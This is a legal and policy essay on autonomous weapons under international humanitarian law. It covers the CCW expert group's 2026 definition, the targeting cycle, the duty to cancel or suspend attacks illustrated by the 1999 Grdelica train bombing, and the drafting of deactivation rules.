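# Stopping autonomous weapons and assigning responsibility for them across the targeting cycle

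## Autonomous weapons, the targeting cycle and the laws of war

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons existed before the debate about them. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for Soviet submarines and would release a torpedo at one on its own. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, rates the risk of a mistaken attack by CAPTOR as extremely low because nothing civilian moved at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Few battlefields are so clear of civilians and friendly forces.

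In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who opposes a ban, counts the Phalanx and the Israeli Harpy among the many weapons that already use autonomy. Both are in service today. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, which warships carry as a last defense against missiles. An incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds, so they can switch the gun to an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at fast objects closing on the ship. The Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until its sensor picks up the signal of an enemy radar and then dives into the radar. Unlike the Phalanx, which covers a small space around a ship with its crew a few meters away, the Harpy flies far from the people who launched it, and they may not know which radar it will hit.

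### The definition of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For most of that time they could not agree on a definition. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report that includes one in paragraph 25. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it.

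In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the main sentence of a definition of these systems ("LAWS" in UN texts). It covers at least one weapon and the technical parts "operating together" with it, if the whole is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking ("engaging", in military language) a target with deadly results, without intervention by "a human being operating the system". Deptula quotes a shorter definition from the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, which describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

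The word "capable" makes the definition depend on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or its designers' purpose. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put this understanding on record shortly before the adoption, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The group had considered wording about purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. On this reading, a Phalanx is a LAWS because it could bring down a crewed aircraft, even though its makers built it to stop missiles. It remains a LAWS while the crew operates it manually.

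South Africa had wanted the definition to cover only systems that can "positively identify" a target, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of the session's first morning. The aim was more certainty about targets, but the change could have excluded weapons too crude to identify targets reliably, both from the definition and from any rules that states build on it.

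The hardest bargaining concerned weapons whose targets a person has already picked. A system does not escape the definition merely because people told it in advance what kind of thing to look for. It does escape if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target, or a "specific group of targets". Three American weapons that CNAS describes show how this works out:

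- LOCAAS was a small loitering missile for use against mobile missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles for anything that matched the signatures in its library. People chose the class of target and the weapon chose the launcher, so it would be a LAWS. The Pentagon tested it successfully and never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks too high.
- The CBU-105 is a bomb that guides itself to a group of armored vehicles and releases 40 small charges, each of which finds a vehicle for itself. Since a person chose the group, it falls outside the definition. The Pentagon likewise calls such weapons semi-autonomous.
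- The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew toward one enemy ship. If it found nothing on arrival, it searched the whole area into which that ship could have sailed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh asked for "group of specific targets" instead (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, afternoon transcript). The word order decides the case of the CBU-105, because under their wording a person would have to pick each vehicle and not just the column. In den Bosch kept the original order, arguing that the alternative would treat every member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" superfluous.

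Ireland called the whole exception a loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a weapon operates and the farther it ranges. The Tomahawk raises this concern because a person chose the ship, but the missile might have met a different one first. Brazil proposed language to address the problem. In another United Nations transcript, a different delegation objected to adding "the moment of engagement" to the test, on the grounds that the critical judgment is complete once a person has determined the target. That is a fair account of who made the choice, but it doesn't protect a fishing boat that has since sailed into the search area.

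States also argued for years over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that disarmament campaigners publish from the talks, summarized the case against it in September 2025: death is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon, and autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy objects. The main sentence of the chair's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to death only through the word "lethal". South Korea pressed for an explicit reference, and the adopted sentence has one. But a sub-paragraph keeps a system inside the definition even when a particular use kills nobody, so a Harpy that destroys an unattended radar is still a LAWS. The American directive avoids the problem by covering both lethal and non-lethal force, as the annotated text from CNAS (2023) shows.

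Paragraph 25 is a working definition and binds no one. Türkiye put on record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive. The rest of the group's report, including its provisions on human control, went to the treaty's review conference in November 2026 with a recommendation that the conference endorse it.

### Software that recommends targets

A program that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon. It sorts sensor data or intelligence and presents possible targets to a person, who decides whether to order an attack. The American air-defense network SAGE worked this way from the late 1950s. It combined reports from many radars into aircraft tracks and showed which defenses could intercept them to its operators, who gave the order. The US military's Maven Smart System and the Israeli army's "Gospel" are current examples of targeting software.

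Such software stays outside the definition because a human gives an order between the recommendation and the shot, but in a network that order can be hard to locate. Earlier drafts of paragraph 25 required "functionally integrated" components. Sari gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, which was not part of the weapon under that wording because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. It could cover a sensor that spots a target, an analytical program that validates it and a launcher elsewhere that fires, even if the combination is different an hour later. In den Bosch told the group that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this in the EJIL: Talk! post, and points out that states might now have to put sensors and software through the legal review that treaty law prescribes for new weapons.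 The doubt seems justified. A program that makes recommendations is outside the definition while a person acts on its output, but arguably inside it once somebody connects that output to a launcher.

### Consent, veto and "the loop"

Soldiers and engineers usually say that a person is "in the loop" if a weapon attacks only when that person approves (consent), and "on the loop" if it attacks unless that person objects in time (veto). "Out of the loop" means that nobody can approve or veto an attack after the weapon is activated.

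The difference between consent and veto matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming. A weapon that needs consent then holds its fire, while one that fires unless vetoed shoots. This is why the American directive counts "operator-supervised" weapons, which work by veto, as autonomous.

One machine can often work in more than one of these ways. The Patriot air-defense system and the Navy's Aegis system have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. Crews can quickly take back control, as they must when friendly aircraft are nearby. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials, who may approve a fully autonomous weapon. It does not require a person in or on the loop, a common misreading that CNAS corrects.

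People who describe a human as "in the loop" or "out of the loop" seldom say which loop they mean. The officer who launches a Harpy is out of the loop for the last minutes of its flight, but somebody chose the area, the hour and the type of radar to attack as part of a much longer targeting process.

### The targeting cycle

NATO doctrine divides joint targeting into six phases. The phases form a cycle because the results of one attack shape the guidance for the next.

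| Phase | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's intent, objectives and guidance | The aims of the operation, the kinds of target that forces may attack, and limits such as rules of engagement | Political leaders set the limits; the joint force commander sets objectives within them |
| 2. Target development | A prioritized list of targets, checked against intelligence and law, and a list of places that forces must not strike | Staff propose targets; the commander or a targeting board approves the list |
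| 3. Capabilities analysis | Options for each target: which weapon, with what effect and what likely harm to civilians | Planners and weapons specialists recommend; nobody orders an attack yet |
| 4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment | Approved targets, with a unit responsible for each | The joint force commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | A detailed plan, then the attack | The unit's commander, and the crew or operator |
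| 6. Assessment | A finding on what the attack hit and what it achieved | Analysts report; the commander decides whether to attack again |

Suppose a commander wants to open a route for aircraft through enemy air defenses. Staff list the known radar sites and record the signal each type of radar emits. Planners compare a cruise missile with a Harpy and estimate who is likely to be near the radars. The commander gives the task to a unit, which sets the Harpy's search area and launches it. The unit therefore activates the weapon only in phase 5, after people have made most of the decisions about what it may attack. Afterwards, analysts study images of the wreckage to find out whether the Harpy struck a radar.

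Within phase 5, officers also use a shorter sequence, which Deptula calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A person or machine detects a possible target (find), establishes what and where it is (fix) and follows it as it moves (track). The target step covers choosing a weapon, checking the attack against the law and the rules of engagement, and approving it. The attack follows (engage), then a quick assessment of the result (assess), which continues in phase 6. People carry out or supervise each step with a crewed aircraft, but a Harpy goes from find to engage without them. Deptula sees the gain in speed as a decisive advantage, but it also removes the pauses in which a person might have called off the attack.

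The amount of work done before phase 5 depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting is for targets that staff know about early enough to plan for, such as a bridge or a headquarters, and the early phases may take days or weeks. Dynamic targeting is for targets that are unexpected or found too late to include in the plan. The standard example is a missile launcher that fires and drives away. The checks of phases 2 to 4 still apply, but a few people must complete them in minutes, mostly at the "target" step. LOCAAS was meant for such launchers. With a weapon like that, the only checks on a particular launcher are those that the weapon's designers and operators put into it beforehand.

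### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies in every phase of the targeting cycle. Its fullest written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined that treaty, but the basic rules also bind states as customary law.

The rule of *distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must also spare fighters who are surrendering or who are out of action because of wounds or sickness.

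*Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

The principle of *precautions* requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

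All of these duties fall on people. As the British delegate told the expert group, "It is not the system that exercises legal agency, it is the human."

Lawyers disagree about how far the rules restrict autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits where, when and how forces may use them but cannot support a blanket ban. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations, against wounded or surrendering fighters as well as civilians. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would confine the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because the status of other objects can change. Its example is a civilian bus that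 carries soldiers in the morning but is an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike.

Deptula replies that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate, since by definition they select their targets. This does not follow, because a weapon can select the wrong ones. A better argument for autonomous weapons is that people make mistakes too. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and that people made most of those mistakes. That is a strong reason to want better identification, but it does not show whether a given weapon would identify targets more accurately in the same place.

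The bus also shows why a lawful decision at launch may not be enough. Facts change between the commander's guidance and the impact, and the people who could respond are spread over six phases, each with a different view of the target and different means of intervening. For each phase, we need to know whether a person can stop the weapon at that point and whether that person knows what they are accountable for.

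## The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that they are not aiming at a military objective, that the target has special protection (as hospitals do), or that the expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the military advantage. The duty covers facts that change or come to light after somebody has ordered the attack. Suspending an attack means holding fire until, for example, a second aircraft has taken a closer look.

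### Who has to stop, and when

The clause says that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" but doesn't specify who must do it. The clause before it, on verifying targets and choosing weapons, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which points to commanders and their staff. The duty to cancel has no such limit, so the natural reading is that it binds anyone able to stop the attack, down to the pilot or the soldier at a console. An order from above doesn't change this. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who argue against a ban on autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop*, point out that a commander's decision doesn't relieve everyone else involved of their own responsibility to obey the law.

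The duty to cancel or suspend an attack starts only when the problem "becomes apparent", which has to mean apparent to a person. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), attackers must keep collecting and analyzing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. But if the weapon sends no pictures back and nobody is watching, a bus full of civilians can park beside the target while the weapon is on its way and the duty never starts. Any fault must then lie in the earlier decision to attack without being able to see the target.

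The duty also applies only if there is an attack to cancel or suspend. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, a definition that is clear for a rifle shot but not for a weapon that circles for two hours before selecting a target. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack starts when a person activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC considers each engagement of a person or object a separate attack and holds that all of them begin at activation. It cites the CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines, under which several of the usual rules on attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine, before anyone steps on it.

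On the ICRC's reading of when an attack starts, the duty to cancel runs for the whole two hours. If the attack instead starts at target selection, the duty covers only the time from selection to impact, perhaps a few seconds. The long search before selection then falls under the vaguer duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists as Rule 19 that each party must "do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" on much the same grounds as in Article 57(2)(b), in civil wars as well as wars between states. The treaty text looks stricter because it omits "feasible", but it can hardly oblige gunners to call back a shell in flight, and the ICRC itself adds the word when it restates the treaty duty.

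"Feasible" means practically possible in all the circumstances of the moment, military as well as humanitarian. This standard excuses attackers from many precautions. Schmitt and Thurnher judge feasibility by what a reasonable attacker would do, and count the survival of the weapon and its crew among the military circumstances. A commander could decline to send a drone for a closer look if the enemy would probably shoot it down, or if the drone would save more civilians elsewhere.

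Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked at the US Naval War College, count Article 57 among the customary rules that bind even non-members of the Protocol, such as the United States. States disagree about how much it requires. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September 2026, the American delegate told the CCW expert group that three things are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. The delegate did not include intervening in a weapon's operation, since this is "at times not feasible". Israel, another non-member, said that people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. But Pakistan, which signed the Protocol and never ratified it, wants people to keep a real ability to constrain the weapon, so whether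 a state is a member is a poor guide to its position.

### Soldiers who surrender or fall wounded

An attack on a lawful target can also become unlawful because the target surrenders. Article 41 of the Protocol, which protects surrendering and wounded soldiers, covers anyone whom the attacker recognizes, or should recognize, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* traces the protection of those who surrender to the lack of any military need to attack them. Article 57(2)(b) does not mention these soldiers, but the ban on attacking them has the same practical effect, because anyone who sees that a target is surrendering must stop the attack if they still can.

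A tank usually remains a military objective throughout a weapon's flight, but the ICRC notes that a person's status can change within seconds. The signs of that change are hard to read. States disagree even on the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a wish to negotiate. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. The ICRC warns that deploying swarms that cannot recognize surrender could breach the ban on denying quarter, which prohibits fighting so as to leave no survivors.

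### The train at Grdelica

At about 11:40 on the morning of 12 April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said that the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. While the bomb was in flight, a passenger train with five carriages moved onto the bridge, and the bomb cut one of the carriages in half. The aircraft then came round and launched a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that bomb also hit the train. A committee that reviewed the air campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, put the death toll at ten or more. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) gives a figure of 20.

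The crew launched the bomb from many miles away and never saw the bridge directly. The person controlling the bomb watched the aim point on a screen about five inches across. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the train came into the picture less than a second before impact, too late to "dump the bomb". He showed reporters the cockpit video, in which the train seems to appear suddenly. Months later, a German newspaper reported that the video had run at three times its real speed. Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings* (2000) reports NATO's spokesman's explanation that analysts sped up the tape because they had so much to review each day.

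Ekkehard Wenz, who made a technical study of the footage, concluded that the crew had considerably more time than NATO claimed. The ICTY committee did not decide who was right. It said that even on Wenz's estimate, the person controlling the bomb had less than seven or eight seconds to react, was in a fast aircraft and probably had several other things to do.

It is less clear what the crew could still have changed in those seconds. Clark said that the bomb was "locked", but the committee noticed that the aim point dropped by a couple of feet when the bomb was within a few seconds of impact, so some correction was apparently still possible. Steering the bomb clear of a bridge with a train on it would have taken a much larger correction. The last stopping moment, meaning the latest time at which a command could still have changed what the bomb hit, probably fell very close to the moment when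 the train came into view.

None of this applies to the second bomb. By then the crew knew they had hit a train, and they could have cancelled the attack by not launching again. Clark said the pilot believed he still had to accomplish his mission and aimed at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. But smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward. Wenz estimated that the whole bridge was 50 meters long.

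The committee found that the bridge was a lawful target and that the crew had not aimed at the train. It saw no basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate that bomb or the responsibility of superiors. Amnesty International thought the second bomb appeared to violate Article 57. It also blamed NATO for the first, because NATO could have flown an aircraft over the area beforehand and could have waited for the train to pass.

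Carla Del Ponte, the prosecutor, told IWPR, which reported on the tribunal, that the conclusions differed for several reasons. One was that her office, unlike Amnesty, needed evidence that would prove a case in court beyond reasonable doubt. The committee's recommendation was therefore about whether to prosecute, and it does not settle whether the crew broke the duty to cancel. Amnesty has the stronger argument about the second bomb, because the crew knew that there were civilians on a short bridge they could not see properly, and NATO never claimed that the bridge had to be destroyed at that moment.

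Two days later, near Djakovica in Kosovo, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles on the road for about an hour and a half and killed some 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. According to the ICTY committee's timeline, somebody raised a doubt at about 12:40 because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 13:00, an order was given to suspend the attacks until someone could verify the target. The committee counted the suspension in NATO's favor and again recommended no investigation.

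At both Grdelica and Djakovica, people could realistically stop only the next bomb. Before launching again, the pilots had to come round and look, which gave them and their commanders time to think, whether or not they used it. An autonomous weapon that can strike several times removes that pause, unless someone can contact it between strikes.

### Whether attackers must stay able to cancel

Suppose nobody can contact a weapon after launch, and the people who launched it then learn from another source that its target is civilian. They ought to cancel the attack but cannot. Have they broken the law?

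According to the United Nations transcript, Norway's delegate told the expert group that Article 57 requires reassessment as circumstances change, so a judgment made before activation will not always be enough. On this view, if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon at that point. Norway did not think that this meant constant direct control. Pakistan supported Norway by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. It argued that if the law required only care, a diligent commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing".

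There is an ordinary idea about obligations behind this. Someone who has promised to answer the phone cannot plead that they threw it away.

The argument would also prohibit artillery, since gunners cannot recall a shell, yet Article 57 does not ban artillery. Finland made the broader point in the same debate that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Singapore gave the example of air defense, where the threat arrives within seconds and a person would have no time to intervene meaningfully.

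On this view, feasibility depends on the weapon actually in use. If it has no data link, cancelling the attack is not feasible, so attackers who fail to cancel it do not breach a duty that requires only what is feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise expect that launch will most likely be the last opportunity for a human decision with weapons that work under water or amid heavy jamming, but they do not regard such weapons as unlawful on that ground.

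A shell, though, is usually in the air for a minute or two and lands roughly where the gunners aimed it. When a weapon searches for targets for hours, the facts have much more time to change. And if the feasibility of cancelling or suspending an attack depended only on the weapon in use, an army could reduce its legal duties by buying weapons without a communications link.

The ICRC addresses this by asking about feasibility earlier, when the attacker chooses a weapon. It argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If the attacker could feasibly have used a weapon that allows a person to intervene before the strike, such as a crewed aircraft or an autonomous weapon that operators can quickly deactivate, the rules on precautions may require that choice. This obligation comes from the duty in Article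 57(2)(a) to choose means that minimize civilian harm, so it does not depend on a broader reading of the duty to cancel.

Schmitt and Thurnher reach a similar rule from the other side of the debate. They hold that forces may use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available system could achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. But they compare overall expected harm, so a weapon that nobody can recall would pass if its sensors made it safer than the piloted alternative, which they think will sometimes happen. The ICRC puts more weight on the chance to intervene.

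When there is no suitable alternative, an attacker who cannot intervene later has to take more care beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher say that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes since a person last programmed it. In one of their examples, the weapon's settings rely on observations of when people come and go in an area, which may be out of date by the time it strikes.

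The ICRC takes the stricter view that commanders must satisfy themselves in advance that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes. It considers this possible only with tight limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Legal scholars from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security took a related position in a joint statement to the expert group, recorded in the United Nations transcript. They would require those who plan or decide on an attack to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time, and would let them exercise control through measures taken before the weapon's use, during it, or both.

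The operators of a weapon that searches for radars near a main road might reasonably let it search for two hours if they can watch the road and recall the weapon. If they cannot, they might have to limit the search to ten minutes in the middle of the night, when the road is empty, or not launch the weapon at all.

This middle view has the strongest legal basis. It relies on duties to choose weapons carefully and to estimate harm, which both camps accept, and it doesn't outlaw artillery. But tight limits only make surprises less likely, and don't help when one happens anyway. If attackers launch within sensible limits and then see, through another drone, an ambulance pull up beside the target, they have probably broken no rule, even though the people in the ambulance may die. This is partly why some states want treaty rules on deactivation that go beyond Article 57.

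### Relying on the weapon's own sensors

Finland's delegate also told the expert group that on-board intelligence can abort an attack even after a person can no longer intervene. The idea is appealing in a case like Grdelica, where software that recognized trains might have reacted in a fraction of a second that was too short for the crew to act, provided that the bomb could still steer away.

Schmitt and Thurnher describe "shut-down criteria" for autonomous weapons. Programmers or operators set a threshold for civilian harm, and the weapon breaks off the attack, or prompts an operator for guidance, if its own estimate of that harm is higher. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that in intense fighting it would generally be reasonable to accept one civilian casualty for an enemy tank. A second threshold could cover doubt about what the target is, so that signs of a child, such as a small body, would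 count heavily against an attack. They compare these settings to rules of engagement. The legal judgment remains with the people who choose the thresholds and with the commander who decides that the weapon is fit for a particular place.

Attackers may even be obliged to use such sensors. Schmitt and Thurnher think that if a weapon has sensors that can tell military from civilian aircraft, it would clearly be unlawful to launch it with them switched off where civilian aircraft might be present. But the ICRC rightly maintains that such technical features alone do not satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. A sensor can pick up only some of the changes that make an attack unlawful. It may be able to count the people standing near a tank, but no camera on the weapon can detect that the enemy's army has begun to collapse since the launch and that destroying the tank now brings too little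 advantage to justify endangering them. Sensors also fail in ordinary ways, as when the second bomb at Grdelica flew into smoke and cloud.

People can use a weapon's on-board sensors to help carry out the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, as long as someone has judged beforehand that the sensors are good enough for the place and time. Anyone watching the attack still has the duty themselves. An operator who sees a civilian bus that the weapon has failed to detect must call off the attack if they still can.

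## Rules that require a weapon to be stoppable

Article 57 requires people to cancel an attack that has become unlawful if they can, but it does not require anyone to design or buy weapons that make cancelling possible. A few other rules do apply to the weapon itself. The oldest of them concern sea mines, which explode without a person present to make the decision.

### The rules on mines

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines off the coast of Manchuria, and many drifted away. At the 1907 Hague conference, China's delegate said these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people in fishing boats and other small craft.

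Under Hague Convention VIII, member states may lay drifting contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, only if the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss their target.

The rule on drifting mines allows a mine to stay live while somebody controls it, but requires it to become harmless within an hour after that control ends. If the same rule applied to loitering munitions, one that lost its radio link would have to become harmless within an hour, and one that nobody could contact after launch could fly for only an hour.

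Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers only contact mines and torpedoes, and it applies only in wars where every belligerent has joined it. The American CAPTOR mine detected submarines by sound rather than contact, so the convention's rules on mines did not cover it, although the rule on torpedoes would apply to the torpedo inside it.

States wrote stricter rules for land mines into the CCW's Amended Protocol II of 1996, which China, Russia, the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have all joined. The strictest rules cover mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, because soldiers can't easily fence off or guard such a minefield. Forces may scatter anti-personnel mines only if the mines destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that disables any remaining mines within 120 days, with a small permitted failure rate. Article 6(3) is much looser on scattered anti-vehicle mines.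 It requires a self-destruct or self-neutralization device and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the mine has to stop working when it no longer serves its military purpose.

Armies that lay anti-personnel mines by hand can either use mines that meet the same technical standard, or mark, fence and guard the minefield and clear it before they leave.

These rules mainly limit how long a weapon stays dangerous after people have lost it or left it behind. None of them requires a stop command. A guard can keep villagers out of a minefield but usually can't switch the mines off, and a mine with a 30-day timer can still kill someone on the second day. A duty to build weapons that a person can call off during an attack would therefore be new, although Ukraine was right to tell the CCW expert group that measures of control have parallels going back to 1907.

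### What "and/or" permits

The CCW GGE on LAWS has been drafting a deactivation rule specifically for autonomous weapons. Its rolling text of 18 December 2025 lists the rule among measures for human judgment and control. Under the draft, states should ensure that a LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a built-in mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Amended Protocol II defines all three for mines. Self-destruction destroys the munition, self-neutralization makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential part, such as a battery, has permanently run out.

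Suppose an army is choosing between two loitering munitions. One has a radio that lets the operator call it off but no timer, so if the enemy jams the radio, it keeps searching until it runs out of fuel. The other has a timer that destroys it after two hours but no radio, so the operator can't call it off if an ambulance parks beside its target after twenty minutes. Both munitions satisfy the December text, because its "and/or" doesn't require the army to pay for both a radio and a timer.

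There is a respectable case for accepting either a timer or a stop command. A timer still works when the enemy jams every frequency, and some weapons operate where radio doesn't reach, such as deep under water. But a timer only limits how long the danger lasts, while a stop command deals with a particular mistake that somebody has noticed. Treating them as substitutes makes sense for a mine that has outlived its purpose, but much less for a weapon that is doing what its operators asked after the situation around it has changed.

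The December text also does not define "timely". An operator might need 40 seconds to get a command through to a weapon that strikes ten seconds after choosing a target. That operator could shut the weapon down well before it attacks a second target, but could not save the people near the first. It would be sensible to count a stop command as timely only if it takes effect by the weapon's last stopping moment.

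Two other measures in the December list affect whether people can stop the weapon. The first would limit, among other things, the number of engagements a LAWS can undertake on its own. After the last permitted strike, the weapon would have to wait for a person, much as the pilots at Grdelica had to come round before launching a second bomb. The second would prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. If the software could extend the weapon's search area or flying time, the limits operators set before launch would offer little protection.

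### The deactivation measure in September 2026

The text went through several more versions. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a new rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft final report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, as well as extra suggestions from the chair. Paragraph numbers changed between versions, so a reference to "paragraph 38" is unclear without the date of the draft.

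Delegates' descriptions in the United Nations transcript suggest that, by the afternoon of 1 September, the measure was for operators to be able to deactivate or neutralize a LAWS in a timely manner. It apparently no longer included the alternative of a self-destruct mechanism. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralize, and the United Arab Emirates called it an important operational guarantee if a weapon departs from its task or the law. Sri Lanka wanted deactivation as part of real-time human control.

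China wanted self-destruction included again. Its delegate pointed out that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, and proposed that developers build in appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". This would have moved the measure from the weapon's use to its design, where it belongs, because nobody can add a stop command to a weapon in flight. But "as needed" lets the developer, or the government paying the developer, decide whether the capabilities are needed.

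The American delegate objected to the phrase "in a timely manner," arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon operates. The United States instead proposed wording based on Article 6(3) of Amended Protocol II. Under that wording, forces would have to take all feasible measures to deactivate or neutralize a LAWS once it no longer served the military purpose for which it was activated.

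Article 6(3) covers scattered anti-vehicle mines. For scattered anti-personnel mines, the same protocol requires self-destruction and self-deactivation whether or not they are feasible. The anti-vehicle rule may be a fair model for a munition that attacks tanks, but the stricter rule is the closer precedent for an autonomous weapon that attacks people. Both rules also address the danger of leftover weapons. A munition heading for a radar beside a parked ambulance still serves its military purpose, so the American wording on deactivation would not require anyone to be able to stop it.

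The United States had a separate proposal for that case, partly in answer to Ireland's worry about the time that can pass between a human decision and its effects. It would have listed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, again to the extent feasible. This was arguably closer to a stopping rule than the chair's text, because it dealt with stopping a particular engagement. Its weakness is the feasibility exception, which again favors an army that buys munitions without a link.

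Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were requirements. Israel wanted to introduce the list with "can include, where appropriate", Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC replied that every measure is necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It noted that the list sets no thresholds, such as a maximum flying time, and reflects what armed forces do with existing weapons. The deactivation measure contains the word "can", so it calls only for an ability to stop the weapon and leaves open whether anyone uses that ability.

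Pakistan wanted binding language, but as a compromise it proposed that if the group could not make the list mandatory, it should not make it optional either. Norway thought the chair's introductory wording already achieved this and called it clever. It was probably clever diplomacy, but engineers can't use it to decide whether to fit a receiver.

The chair's text no longer included a limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. Norway conceded that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it but wanted the more concrete guidance, since a weapon that needs new authorization after a set number of strikes stays closer to what its commander intended.

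The chair's wording allowed a substantial change to mission parameters only if a human made or authorized it. Belgium noted that this could be any human, including a manufacturer's employee who approves a change the weapon proposes, and asked for "a human operating the system". Israel preferred to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, because lawful updates may take place within preset limits without anyone's involvement at the time. That is reasonable for a change of route around bad weather. But for a longer search or a wider area, Israel's wording would rely on the weapon's software to comply with IHL before any person has considered how IHL applies to the change.

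### "Throughout the operation of the system"

The sharpest exchange was over the general paragraph before this list. The chair had proposed that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon will comply with IHL. Pakistan objected to the word "provided", arguing that a state could make that determination in good faith before launch and count it as control, whatever the weapon then did.

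On 1 September Ireland proposed an alternative under which constant direct human control would not be necessary, but people would have to make the legal judgments and keep the capacity to give effect to them "throughout the operation of the system". Norway supported the idea and offered its own version, which expressly covered cases where changing circumstances call for a new assessment. Denmark found Ireland's proposal particularly promising, and Belgium, Colombia and Ecuador were also ready to work with it.

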